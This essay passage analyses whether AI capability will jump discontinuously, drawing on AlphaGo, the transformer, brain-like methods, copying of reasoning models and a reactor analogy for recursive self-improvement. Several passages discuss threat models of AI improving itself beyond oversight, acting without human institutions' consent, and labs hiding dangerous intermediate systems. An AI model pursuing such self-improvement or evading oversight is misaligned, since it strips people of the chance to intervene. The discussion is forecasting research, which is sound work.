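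DeepMind's tests give some support to Yudkowsky's point about ideas. Silver and colleagues removed the main parts of the single-machine AlphaGo one at a time. The full program was 961 points above Crazy Stone. Without the value network the lead was 487 points, without the random games 248, and without the policy network 148. A rival with two of the three parts would therefore have had between 15 and 51 percent of AlphaGo's lead. Silver and colleagues later found that a newer kind of network, developed for image recognition, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, and each of these two changes was worth about three years of ordinary progress.

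Yet each of those incomplete programs would have been stronger than Crazy Stone, so with many competitors, somebody would have had good reason to build one first. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook built a similar program in 2015, combining a network that predicted moves with tree search. It reached about the fifth amateur rank, roughly as strong as older programs. The main ingredients were therefore not secret, and DeepMind's larger effort must explain much of its lead.

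Later programs suggest that money was not the whole explanation either. In 2019 David Wu's KataGo overtook Facebook's strongest Go program after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips, using about a fiftieth as much computing. Once DeepMind had shown what worked, one programmer with good ideas and modest hardware could surpass a large company's program.

Developers were not competing on Go strength before DeepMind arrived, so the jump is compatible with the argument from competition. It also shows how far an ability can rise in two years when one rich laboratory takes up a problem that the others have ignored. Christiano agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI progressed as AlphaZero did, the change would be extremely fast, but he expects that ability to attract enormous investment long before then.

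### Chess, and many games with one system

Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had put much more work into it than into Go. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. Yudkowsky guessed that progress had sped up somewhat with AlphaZero, but could not remember anyone being surprised by a break in the trend. He added that DeepMind no longer found chess interesting enough to pursue strength for its own sake, and wanted simpler code that could do more things.

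In the 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points, or roughly one year of progress at the pace Grace's 2013 report found for chess. In Go, DeepMind's programs had gained more than 3,000 points. Christiano would predict this contrast, though the Elo figures exaggerate it, because strong chess players draw most of their games and this keeps their ratings close together. Older search methods also suited chess much better than Go, so neural networks had less to add.

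AI Impacts considered a different claim, that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play many games with one system. To assess this, it asked whether anyone had cared enough about that ability to work on it before, but it had not investigated. It added that one jump among recent advances on many fronts would be weak evidence about where to expect the next.

Before AlphaZero, some people were already interested in programs that could play many games. Researchers at Stanford had organized a yearly contest since 2005, with a $10,000 prize, for programs that must play games they have never seen. In 2015 DeepMind published a single method that learned to play 49 Atari video games. But these efforts do not form one trend that AlphaZero could break. Programs in the contest got the rules shortly before they had to play, whereas DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, for many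 hours and on thousands of chips.

Strength at Go fits the test better. People had been writing Go programs for decades, and Christiano estimates that the jump was equal to about ten years of progress, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a rare event. Whether the jump counts depends on what is treated as a single advance. No program in the table was more than about six years ahead of the one before it. DeepMind got ten years ahead by making several such advances before anyone else caught up, which left rivals about as far behind as a single large advance would have.

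### Leaps within and between systems

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought people misunderstood what kind of jump he expected. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes him as saying that his main point was that different people build systems in different ways and each system improves along its own curve, rather than that an AI system's intelligence would leap while it was learning. Some of those curves are very steep at the start, as when a search engine goes from not working to working a little. He expected a new system to sometimes pass everything humans know "in an afternoon" shortly after its developers get it running.

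His example was AlphaZero. He said that nobody claims it made huge leaps during training, but that it was also not AlphaGo Lee with slightly more training. DeepMind had rebuilt the design, and the new system learned much faster. The published results for AlphaGo Zero match this description. Its rating rose smoothly throughout training, yet within a day and a half it passed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months.

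Grace replied that she also usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. In her view, a leap during training matters only if it makes the finished system discontinuously better than earlier ones. She and Soares therefore agree about what counts as a jump but disagree about how often a new design will produce one.

Fast learning does not by itself produce a jump at the frontier. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play within days, but after its full 40-day run it was only 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master, less than two years of progress at the old rate. Such speed would matter more to anyone trying to supervise a dangerous system during training. AlphaGo Zero took about 36 hours to go from random play to surpassing the version that beat Lee Sedol, so supervisors would have had only that long to intervene, even if it improved smoothly.

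## The transformer and the search for a different approach

Few people were competing on Go when DeepMind took it up, so language is a better test of whether one idea can cause a jump in a crowded field. By 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and many universities were trying to make computers translate and predict text. That summer a team at Google published a new network design, the transformer, and almost every leading AI system since has used it.

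### Whether intelligence is one simple idea

AI Impacts calls the general claim the "one algorithm" argument. People tend to discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps only one, and if the technology is also very valuable, each step brings a large gain. The argument is that intelligence, or something close enough to it, is simple enough to be discovered this way. Its supporters point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Some also suspect that the mental operations a Go player needs would be enough for a large class of intellectual work.

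If nobody has yet found the algorithm for general capability, capability may jump when somebody does. If deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) is already that algorithm, then the missing piece is mostly hardware, which usually improves gradually.

AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Even if simple inventions are more likely than others to cause jumps, most of them don't. The group would find the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often.

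Of the ten large jumps that AI Impacts later confirmed, the 1987 superconductor is the closest example of one caused by a simple idea. Physicists found it by replacing the lanthanum in a known compound with yttrium. A simple discovery can cause a jump even in a crowded field, but one case does not show that this is common.

### What the transformer changed

The leading design for language before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. Details from early in a long passage tend to fade from the summary. Each step also depends on the result of the previous one, so the network can't make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

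In a transformer, each word draws information directly from other words in the text, in proportion to how relevant the network calculates them to be. This operation, called attention, was a few years older than the transformer. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added it to a word-by-word translation network in 2014, and Google Translate began using LSTMs with attention in 2016. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading, so their network could process a whole training passage at once. The transformer therefore had the slightly worse predecessor that Christiano's argument predicts, and millions of people were already using it.

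The transformer's first results were good but not startling. It scored 28.4 points on a standard test of English-to-German translation, compared with about 26.4 for the best earlier system. The record had risen by almost two points a year since August 2015, when it was 23.0, so the transformer added about one year's progress. A smaller transformer also beat the best single network of another recent type, using about a third as much computation.

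The transformer brought a somewhat larger improvement in predicting text, a task that later mattered far more. Researchers score it by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a network is about the next word, so lower is better. In 2018 Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli at Facebook used a transformer to cut the best published perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles from 29.2 to 18.7. The record had fallen to 29.2 from about 40 at the end of 2016, and at that pace their improvement would have taken a little under two years.

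Neither result comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts treats as a rare jump. Developers were competing on both measures, and the transformer, the most important idea in modern AI, brought a moderately large improvement on each.

### The disagreement in 2021

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that successful AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered the transformer as a counterexample, suggesting it was the key to text prediction.

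They returned to the subject on 21 September 2021. Yudkowsky said that if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving and needed a new architecture to get much further, this would be evidence that humans differ from their ape ancestors in kind, not just in brain size. Christiano thought that any new architecture was too low a bar, since OpenAI had already made small changes to its design between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky agreed not to count changes that small, though he did count the transformer. He would not say which future ideas would qualify, because he did not want to help anybody find one.

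Christiano then estimated that an LSTM with "ongoing normalization-style fixes", small adjustments that keep training stable, needed only about three times as much computing as a transformer to predict text equally well. Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converged at large scale. Christiano expected careful adjustments to let the LSTM keep up for longer, but he did not say that the two converged.

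The transformer would have been a minor event if it had given only a threefold advantage. Developers have increased the computing used for notable models by about 4.1 times a year, so they could have made up the difference in about nine months by spending more.

### An advantage that grows with scale

There was already evidence in 2020 that one number could not describe the difference between transformers and LSTMs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had trained both designs at many sizes. The LSTMs matched the transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a network can benefit from remembering more. The gap also widened as the networks grew.

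Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much less computing transformers need than LSTMs to reach the same accuracy. They trained several sizes of each design, up to about 20 million adjustable values for LSTMs and about 29 million for transformers. A transformer advantage of 29 would mean that an LSTM needs 29 times as much computing.

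| Scale of the comparison | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Very small networks, easy target | 7.9 times |
| Small networks, harder target | 29 times |
| Typical training budget of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Typical training budget of 2023 | 352 times |

The first two figures are for a transformer with later refinements and the last is for an early transformer, so if anything the table understates how fast the advantage grew. Earlier estimates of the advantage at compute budgets of about 2017 ranged from 20 to 60 times. All these figures measure arithmetic operations, so they exclude the transformer's other benefit of keeping modern chips busy.

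Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage rose by about 63 percent each year while computing budgets rose 4.1-fold each year. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.2. The next table applies that rate to two imaginary ideas first tested on a small network. In that test, idea A halves the computing needed and idea B doubles it.

| Computing, compared with the first test | Advantage of idea A | Advantage of idea B |
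|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 times | 0.5 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 2.4 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 47 times | 12 times |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 227 times | 57 times |

In the first test, idea A looks like any other useful adjustment. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the computing needed by less than half, and they found no sign that those savings grew with scale. Idea B looks like a failure, and a sensible researcher would drop it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that real ideas like B may exist, and that developers may be unable to recognize them without first running a large experiment.

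Competing developers may all overlook a gain that appears only at a scale nobody has tried, just as the gun makers do not know that speed above 500 m/s is valuable.

Competing developers have missed a substantial improvement at least once since the transformer. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers use larger budgets mostly to build bigger networks, and increase the amount of training text more slowly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that size and text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times more compute-efficient at 2023 budgets, if developers had been following the earlier advice. The mistake lasted about two years even though some of the richest companies in the world were competing on efficiency. It did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it took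 many expensive runs.

### How far to trust the measurement

Christiano was speaking of an LSTM that people continued to improve, whereas Gundlach and colleagues tested a plain one of the kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared transformers with a thoroughly modernized LSTM and found that the LSTM performed somewhat better with the same amount of computation, partly because it needs less of it to combine information across a text. So the older design had far more room for improvement than the 352-fold gap suggests, as Christiano expected.

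But the modernized version appeared only in 2024, and it needed new kinds of memory as well as small fixes. A company that had stayed with LSTMs in 2018 would have been far behind for years. Christiano was right that the transformer was not the only possible route, but his figure of three was much too low for the LSTMs that anyone could build at the time.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain, more so than the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The networks in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than a leading model of 2023, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the trend line far beyond their data, where a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. They also note that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers properly, and that nobody has made the same effort for LSTMs.

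Whether the transformer counts as a jump depends on which trend one compares it with. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the smaller improvements of 2017 to 2023 together improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.6, or 17 percent a year. At that pace, the transformer's 77-fold gain would have taken 27 years, so it was a huge jump in the efficiency of the methods. But performance also depends on spending, and budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would have delivered the same gain in about three years. The gain also arrived gradually, because the first transformers were small and developers took years to build large ones.

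Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this history as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. If part of the smooth trend came from developers spending more on a discovery they already had, the trend is less reassuring than it looks, because it does not show that new ideas arrived steadily.

### A brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most detailed recent case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects language models to stall before they reach general intelligence. He then expects a small group to discover a different, brain-like method and go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most. He does not rule out that this could happen in a single training run.

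His main evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which seems to be a fairly uniform learning system yet can master subjects our ancestors never encountered. He infers from this that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. This quickly brings them to roughly the level of existing human knowledge but makes it hard for them to go beyond it.

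Byrnes compares a brain-like system, which would have to work things out for itself, to AlphaZero. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but after that it needs little more than extra training to become far better. He thinks any obstacle that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from doing anything impressive. He puts the remaining work at between zero and 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the same year, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

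Byrnes also expects the method to need little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4. A group using the method would then not have to sell anything to pay for the next step. Its engineers could keep improving the system instead of preparing a weaker version for customers, so he expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the method. He expects the change to be abrupt even without self-improvement, though he thinks self-improvement could make it faster still.

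Competition would have little effect in this scenario. A half-finished brain-like system would be worse than the language models people already have, so nobody would buy it, just as nobody would buy the gun that fires at 300 m/s. The better language models become, the longer a rival method must develop before it earns money or attracts attention.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Christiano's most obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare where the potential profit is extreme. But he lists some simple ideas that people missed for a long time, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where the player usually hits the ball.

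People overlooked both wheeled suitcases and the torpedo bat, but neither is a good example of a jump. Suitcases got wheels in the early 1970s, but most travellers went on carrying theirs for years. The torpedo bat became famous in the first week of the season, and players on other teams were trying it within days.

He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the language model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the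 Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), that is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects most of them are unnecessary.

A short proof may still exist, so Byrnes could be right that the problem has a simple solution. But the first proof anyone found was enormous and clumsy, and his critics expect AI to follow the same order, with clumsy solutions coming before simple ones. The proof also counts against his prediction that language models would remain research aids like search engines or programming libraries, because Claude's part in it went well beyond that.

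### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on controlling AI systems, wrote the most detailed reply in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that somebody will have a weaker, less efficient version of the method before anybody has the complete one. Developers could combine this version with language models, so its benefits would become part of the existing trend. They could also run it on a giant computing cluster long before it was efficient enough to run on a gaming chip. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on one chip.

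The first half of this has some support. Several designs that differ from the transformer have appeared since 2022, and developers have mostly blended them into it. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published one called Mamba in December 2023, and within four months the company AI21 had released a language model that mixed Mamba layers with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, replaces attention in three-quarters of its layers with a substitute that needs less computation. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that the best of these alternatives match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, and suspected that they all share the same bottleneck.

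Byrnes doubts that his method would combine so easily with imitation. He thinks imitation would hold a brain-like learner back, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a puzzling remark, while a person would ask what it meant. Greenblatt replies that people learn a great deal from one another, and that developers would find some way to use human data because it brings useful results sooner. No one has built a brain-like system on which to test this.

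Greenblatt also questions how quickly a system would pass through the human range. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. A developer already using the largest clusters in the world would have to wait two and a half to four years for its budget to grow that much. Byrnes's small group would hardly be slowed. If its first system ran on ten chips, it would need at most 3,000, which many companies own.

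Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it first appeared. On this view, there may be something like 20 separate innovations, and a system with only some of them should already do something. A reply pointed out that people copying a finished design need not follow the order in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine through many cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

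### What the history of language models suggests

Byrnes later used Gundlach and colleagues' measurements to support his own position. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that improvements to the basic learning method since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain, excluding the transformer itself and the 2022 correction to training recipes. Byrnes concludes that once people have the right approach, they get close to its limits fairly quickly. If so, a new approach would also mature fast.

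One of Byrnes's own examples counts against his argument. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and by early 2026 a program called nanochat could reach the same level for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes roughly a factor of six to cheaper hardware. He divides the rest, about a hundredfold, among better methods (5 times), better use of the chips (2.5 times) and better training text (8 times). Developers of a known design therefore kept finding large savings for seven years. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would not depend on training text and would be cheap to experiment with, which would remove some of these sources of gradual progress. That is reasonable if he is right about the method, but the history of language models is then only weak support for his view.

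The transformer is a poor fit for his expectation that a new approach would be cheap. Its advantage was modest on small machines and grew with the budget, so the companies with the most hardware gained the most from it. If the advantage of the next great idea also grows with the budget, a small group might discover it but could not exploit it alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) predicts that a new approach would start where language models stop and improve at about the same rate. Large laboratories already own the computers, so they could skip most of the five years that passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. The essay also uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate how soon such an approach might come. Under this rule, something that hasn't happened for *a* years has a *t*/(*t* + *a*) chance of happening within the next *t* years. Nine years have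 passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important idea within three years.

Plentiful hardware could also make a jump larger. If a new method needed only a thousandth of the computing that current methods use, a laboratory with a giant cluster could scale it up a thousandfold as soon as it learned how. At the usual growth in budgets, an increase that large would take about five years.

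Greenblatt's reply depends on somebody running a method that still works badly on a large cluster. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the leading laboratories will not take that risk while language models keep improving. They would turn to the alternatives only when progress stalled, and would then spend a few months trying whatever proposals were available. If that is right, a crowded field can leave most alternatives almost unexplored unless somebody else funds them.

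### Who is paying for alternatives

Investors are now funding the search for a different approach. In 2024 the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models are a dead end, left Meta at the end of 2025. In March 2026 his new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion to build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence and sought about $1 billion in early 2026. He wants to build systems that learn from their own experience without human data, similar to what Byrnes describes.

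These sums are small compared with the funding for language models, where OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in March 2025. But the sums are far more than Byrnes thinks his method needs, since a company with 60 researchers does 30 person-years of work in six months. They also weaken the idea that an unknown group in a basement would find the replacement, because some of the best-known researchers in the field are looking for one and have the money and computers to do it.

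The argument from competition depends less on the number of companies than on how many of them work on the same approach. Sutskever has revealed little about his method, and LeCun and Silver are pursuing quite different ones. This resembles the pattern Yudkowsky saw in the history of flight. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, but according to Byrnes, they still disagree about what its layers do.

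Rich investors also make secrecy easier. When Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, he planned to release no product before superintelligence, though he later said this might change. A company that already has $3 billion does not need to sell a slightly worse system first, and if it doesn't release one, its rivals have nothing to copy.

### How fast rivals copied reasoning models

The best recent evidence on copying comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. It trained the model by rewarding reasoning that led to good answers, but it published few details and hid the full reasoning from users. Even so, several rivals had similar models within six months.

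| Date | Developer and model | Time after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite (preview) | 10 weeks |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ (preview) | 11 weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 19 weeks |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 weeks |

DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 on a difficult high-school mathematics contest, and the company published the model and its training method. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30.

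Some of these companies had probably begun similar work before September, so the dates do not show how long copying takes from scratch. They also exclude the lead OpenAI had before it released o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, and later connected that project with the work behind o1. OpenAI's lead over R1 was about 14 months if counted from the first report.

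The advance was moderate when measured in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from ordinary to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, or about 20 months of growth in training budgets, although some test scores rose far more abruptly.

Rivals can also catch up using much less hardware. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* notes that DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, with about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most effective improvements worked best at large scale, as the transformer did.

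*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of three. At the old rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would need about two years to catch up, and at the new rate, seven to ten months. A commenter objected that the high figures depend on a few models, including the same Llama model, whose makers had used a lot of hardware to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expected a result close to the older one.

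Copying on this scale shortens a leader's advantage but does not prevent a jump. The frontier had already advanced by the time OpenAI announced o1, so its rivals' work determined only how long OpenAI kept its lead. Imitation can make the rise in capability more gradual only if rivals see weaker versions and build on them before the version that produces the jump exists.

Suppose a new method takes 18 months to go from its first impressive result to superintelligence, and rivals need four months to copy what they see. If the developer announces its first result immediately, rivals will have similar systems for the last 14 months. If it shows nothing until month 16, they will match that version in month 20, two months after the developer reaches superintelligence. At the short end of Byrnes's range, a single training run would go from the first result to superintelligence in a few weeks, so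 rivals would not have time to copy even a result announced immediately.

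## AI that improves AI: is the dangerous quantity the one being optimized?

Rivals could copy OpenAI's reasoning model because OpenAI sold it, which let them see what it did and that customers wanted it. Yudkowsky doubts that the ability that makes AI dangerous will show up in a product this way. Developers compete to build useful, profitable systems, but he thinks the danger depends mainly on whether a system can improve itself and whether it can act without the consent of human institutions.

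The example of the faster gun showed that competition can keep value in line with cost while performance leaps, and natural selection made humans powerful while favouring something else. Yudkowsky expects a similar mismatch in AI. In a conversation with Christiano on 14 September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano), he said the system that ends the world might be the first to keep improving as it gets more computing, the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first whose improvements to itself lead to further improvements. Customers do not buy any of these properties. He imagined that the company responsible could also use the technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

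Owners may also have reasons to hide an intermediate version. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can almost design working nanofactories, machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Revealing it would attract unwelcome attention, and it could not yet do anything decisive, so its owners would wait, and neither customers nor rivals would learn that it existed.

Christiano thought it unlikely that a technology could help with general problem solving but not with the things people already do with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff". He also thought that anything worth calling AGI technology should at least include using AI to automate AI research, which developers have an obvious reason to want. If he is right, the dangerous ability is one that developers pay for, and the argument from competition covers it. Yudkowsky answered that this matters only if automated research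 is the path that leads to disaster.

### Why world output could stay smooth

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world output, and Yudkowsky objects to both the measure and the forecast. He said caring about output felt "pretty alien" to him. He argues that world output adds up more small things than almost any other quantity, and that most of those things need several inputs, so the other inputs limit the gain from a great improvement in one. He expects output to stay on its trend until an AI can do without the human economy and start its own.

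Suppose a product takes ten equally expensive steps. If AI makes one step free, the product becomes only 10 percent cheaper. If it makes eight free, a given budget buys five times as much, and making the ninth free doubles that to ten times. An economy with many such products would show little gain for a long time, even if AI took over the steps at a constant rate.

Christiano argues in his essay that removing the last people from a process will not cause a sudden jump in its output. He expects that by then they will have been improving the output only modestly, because their employers will have worked around them. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go.

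Yudkowsky added regulation to these bottlenecks. He said that if governments cared so much about doubling world output, they could already open their borders and let people build houses. They don't, so he saw no reason to expect them to let AI build houses. An AI that translates flawlessly would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. Self-driving cars that handle 99 percent of situations could work well in new cities with fenced roads and no other traffic, but nobody is allowed to build those cities. He granted that without such laws, output might double before AGI arrived, though perhaps not within four years.

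Christiano and Cotra thought housing and health care were the wrong industries to look at. Christiano said nobody expected those industries to lead the growth (in Christiano and colleagues). He expected AI to be used mainly to improve hardware and software, where factories and data centres sell to other companies and face fewer regulators. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its chips, and nobody had stopped it. Christiano expected computing hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. He also thought it very likely that output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to be a useful warning.

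Yudkowsky conceded that chipmaking would play a larger part in an AI's self-improvement than he usually imagined if it could absorb much more AI labour without hitting other bottlenecks. Even then, the effect on total output would be small, because quadrupling an industry that makes up 2.5 percent of the world economy adds only 7.5 percent to world output.

Gradualists can therefore stop using world output as a measure and still keep their main claim, by applying it directly to chips and research. Yudkowsky anticipated this move and rejected it, writing that anyone who drops output from the argument should start to doubt the whole way of thinking that led them to expect smooth effects. That goes too far, because the bottlenecks he describes explain why output would grow smoothly even if AI capability did not, but they don't show that AI capability will jump.

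### A reactor just below and just above the threshold

Christiano's essay also argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback does not work like that, and compared a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999, at which a chain reaction dies out, with one of 1.001, at which it grows exponentially.

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. At 0.999, each generation is slightly smaller than the last, and a chain that starts with one neutron produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.999), or about 1,000, before it dies out. If the factor rises to 1.001, the generations grow slightly instead, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

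| Generation | Neutrons in it at 0.999 | Neutrons in it at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1,000th | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000th | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

A change of 0.2 percent in the factor separates a chain that dies out from one that has grown about 22,000-fold. For AI, the factor would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. A system with a factor slightly below 1 gets a limited benefit from working on itself, while one with a factor slightly above 1 could go on improving without help. Their owners might notice no difference between the two systems when they switch them on.

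The analogy is good evidence that smooth inputs can lead to very different outcomes, but it doesn't show how quickly they diverge. After 100 generations the two chains are still almost the same size, and at 1.001 it takes about 700 generations to double. If a generation of AI improvement took a day, one doubling would take nearly two years. Slow doubling also makes real reactors controllable. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium emerge with a delay, mostly of several seconds, so at a factor of 1.001 the power doubles in somewhat less than a minute instead of a fraction of a second.

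A reactor also gives signs that it is close to the threshold. A pile with a steady outside supply of neutrons multiplies that supply by 10 when each generation of neutrons is 0.9 times the size of the last, and by 100 when the ratio is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise as they stacked their pile in 1942, and predicted which layer would make it critical. Human researchers are like the outside supply. If AI multiplies the results of their work, the field should speed up a great deal before AI can sustain progress without them.

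This helps Christiano's argument only if someone measures the right quantity and the factor rises slowly enough for them to react. Fermi knew from theory what to measure, but Yudkowsky doubts that AI researchers have such a theory.

### Which self-improver finishes first

On 21 September Christiano proposed settling the matter by asking how long any given AI system, working by itself, would need to improve itself explosively. He expected the answers to form "a nice graph". His natural guess, based on current progress in hardware and software, was that the time would halve each year.

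Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano might not be far apart on the technology. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours if it was already improving itself, or in a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano believes it would take roughly a couple of years. He ruled out two hours because a system that could do it in two hours would have to come after one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but disagreed that the slower system would clearly come more than two years earlier.

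This depends heavily on the pace. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. If each takes a year, as Christiano guessed, the two-hour system appears 13 years after the two-year one, by which time the two-year system has long since finished. The two-hour system finishes first only if all 13 halvings happen within those two years, at less than about eight weeks each.

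However, a system in between may finish before both. Suppose a developer can start the explosion with today's system or wait for a better one. Waiting leads to an earlier finish as long as each week of delay shortens the explosion by more than a week. If the explosion's length halves at regular intervals, this stops being true when the length falls to 1.44 times that interval, so the system available at that point finishes first.

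| Time for one halving | Delay between the two-year and two-hour systems | Time needed by the system that finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years | 17 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 years | 9 months |
| 8 weeks | 2 years | 12 weeks |
| 1 week | 13 weeks | 10 days |
| 83 minutes | 18 hours | 2 hours |

On a smooth curve, then, the first explosion takes about as long as one or two steps of the progress before it. The first explosion would take two hours only if the time was already halving every 83 minutes. Christiano had made a version of this point to Yudkowsky a week earlier, saying that AI overtakes people in AI research when it is "roughly as fast as the humans". He asked why it should instead overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

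Christiano expected each doubling of what AI can do to take a year while people led the research, and then six months, three months and so on once AI took over. The shrinking doublings would add up to only one more year, and the tenth of them would take about nine hours. Chip shortages and slow experiments would presumably interrupt the series before then. Christiano considered this the most extreme plausible fast takeoff, but rather unlikely, because it assumes that AI simply replaces researchers and has had no physical effect on the economy beforehand. He expected people and AI together to be faster than AI alone for some time, which would make the acceleration more gradual.

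Yudkowsky did not accept that the graph existed. He thought GPT-3 would not improve itself explosively even if it had a billion times longer to think than the systems of 30 years later. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just go on producing web pages, and that there was some minimum below which the question made no sense, but he thought a system would reach that minimum fairly easily. Cotra then described what Christiano accepted was probably their main disagreement. At some point, the time a system needs to improve itself explosively falls from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expects that first number to be quite small, while Christiano expects it to be large and to shrink from there.

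The calculation also requires somebody to start the slow system. Christiano admitted that nobody was building one, since it would be "uselessly slow even if successful". A two-year self-improver would be like the 300 m/s gun if human teams with ordinary tools could make the same progress in one year. His answer has to be that developers will use such a system to assist their researchers, and so benefit from it without leaving it to work alone.

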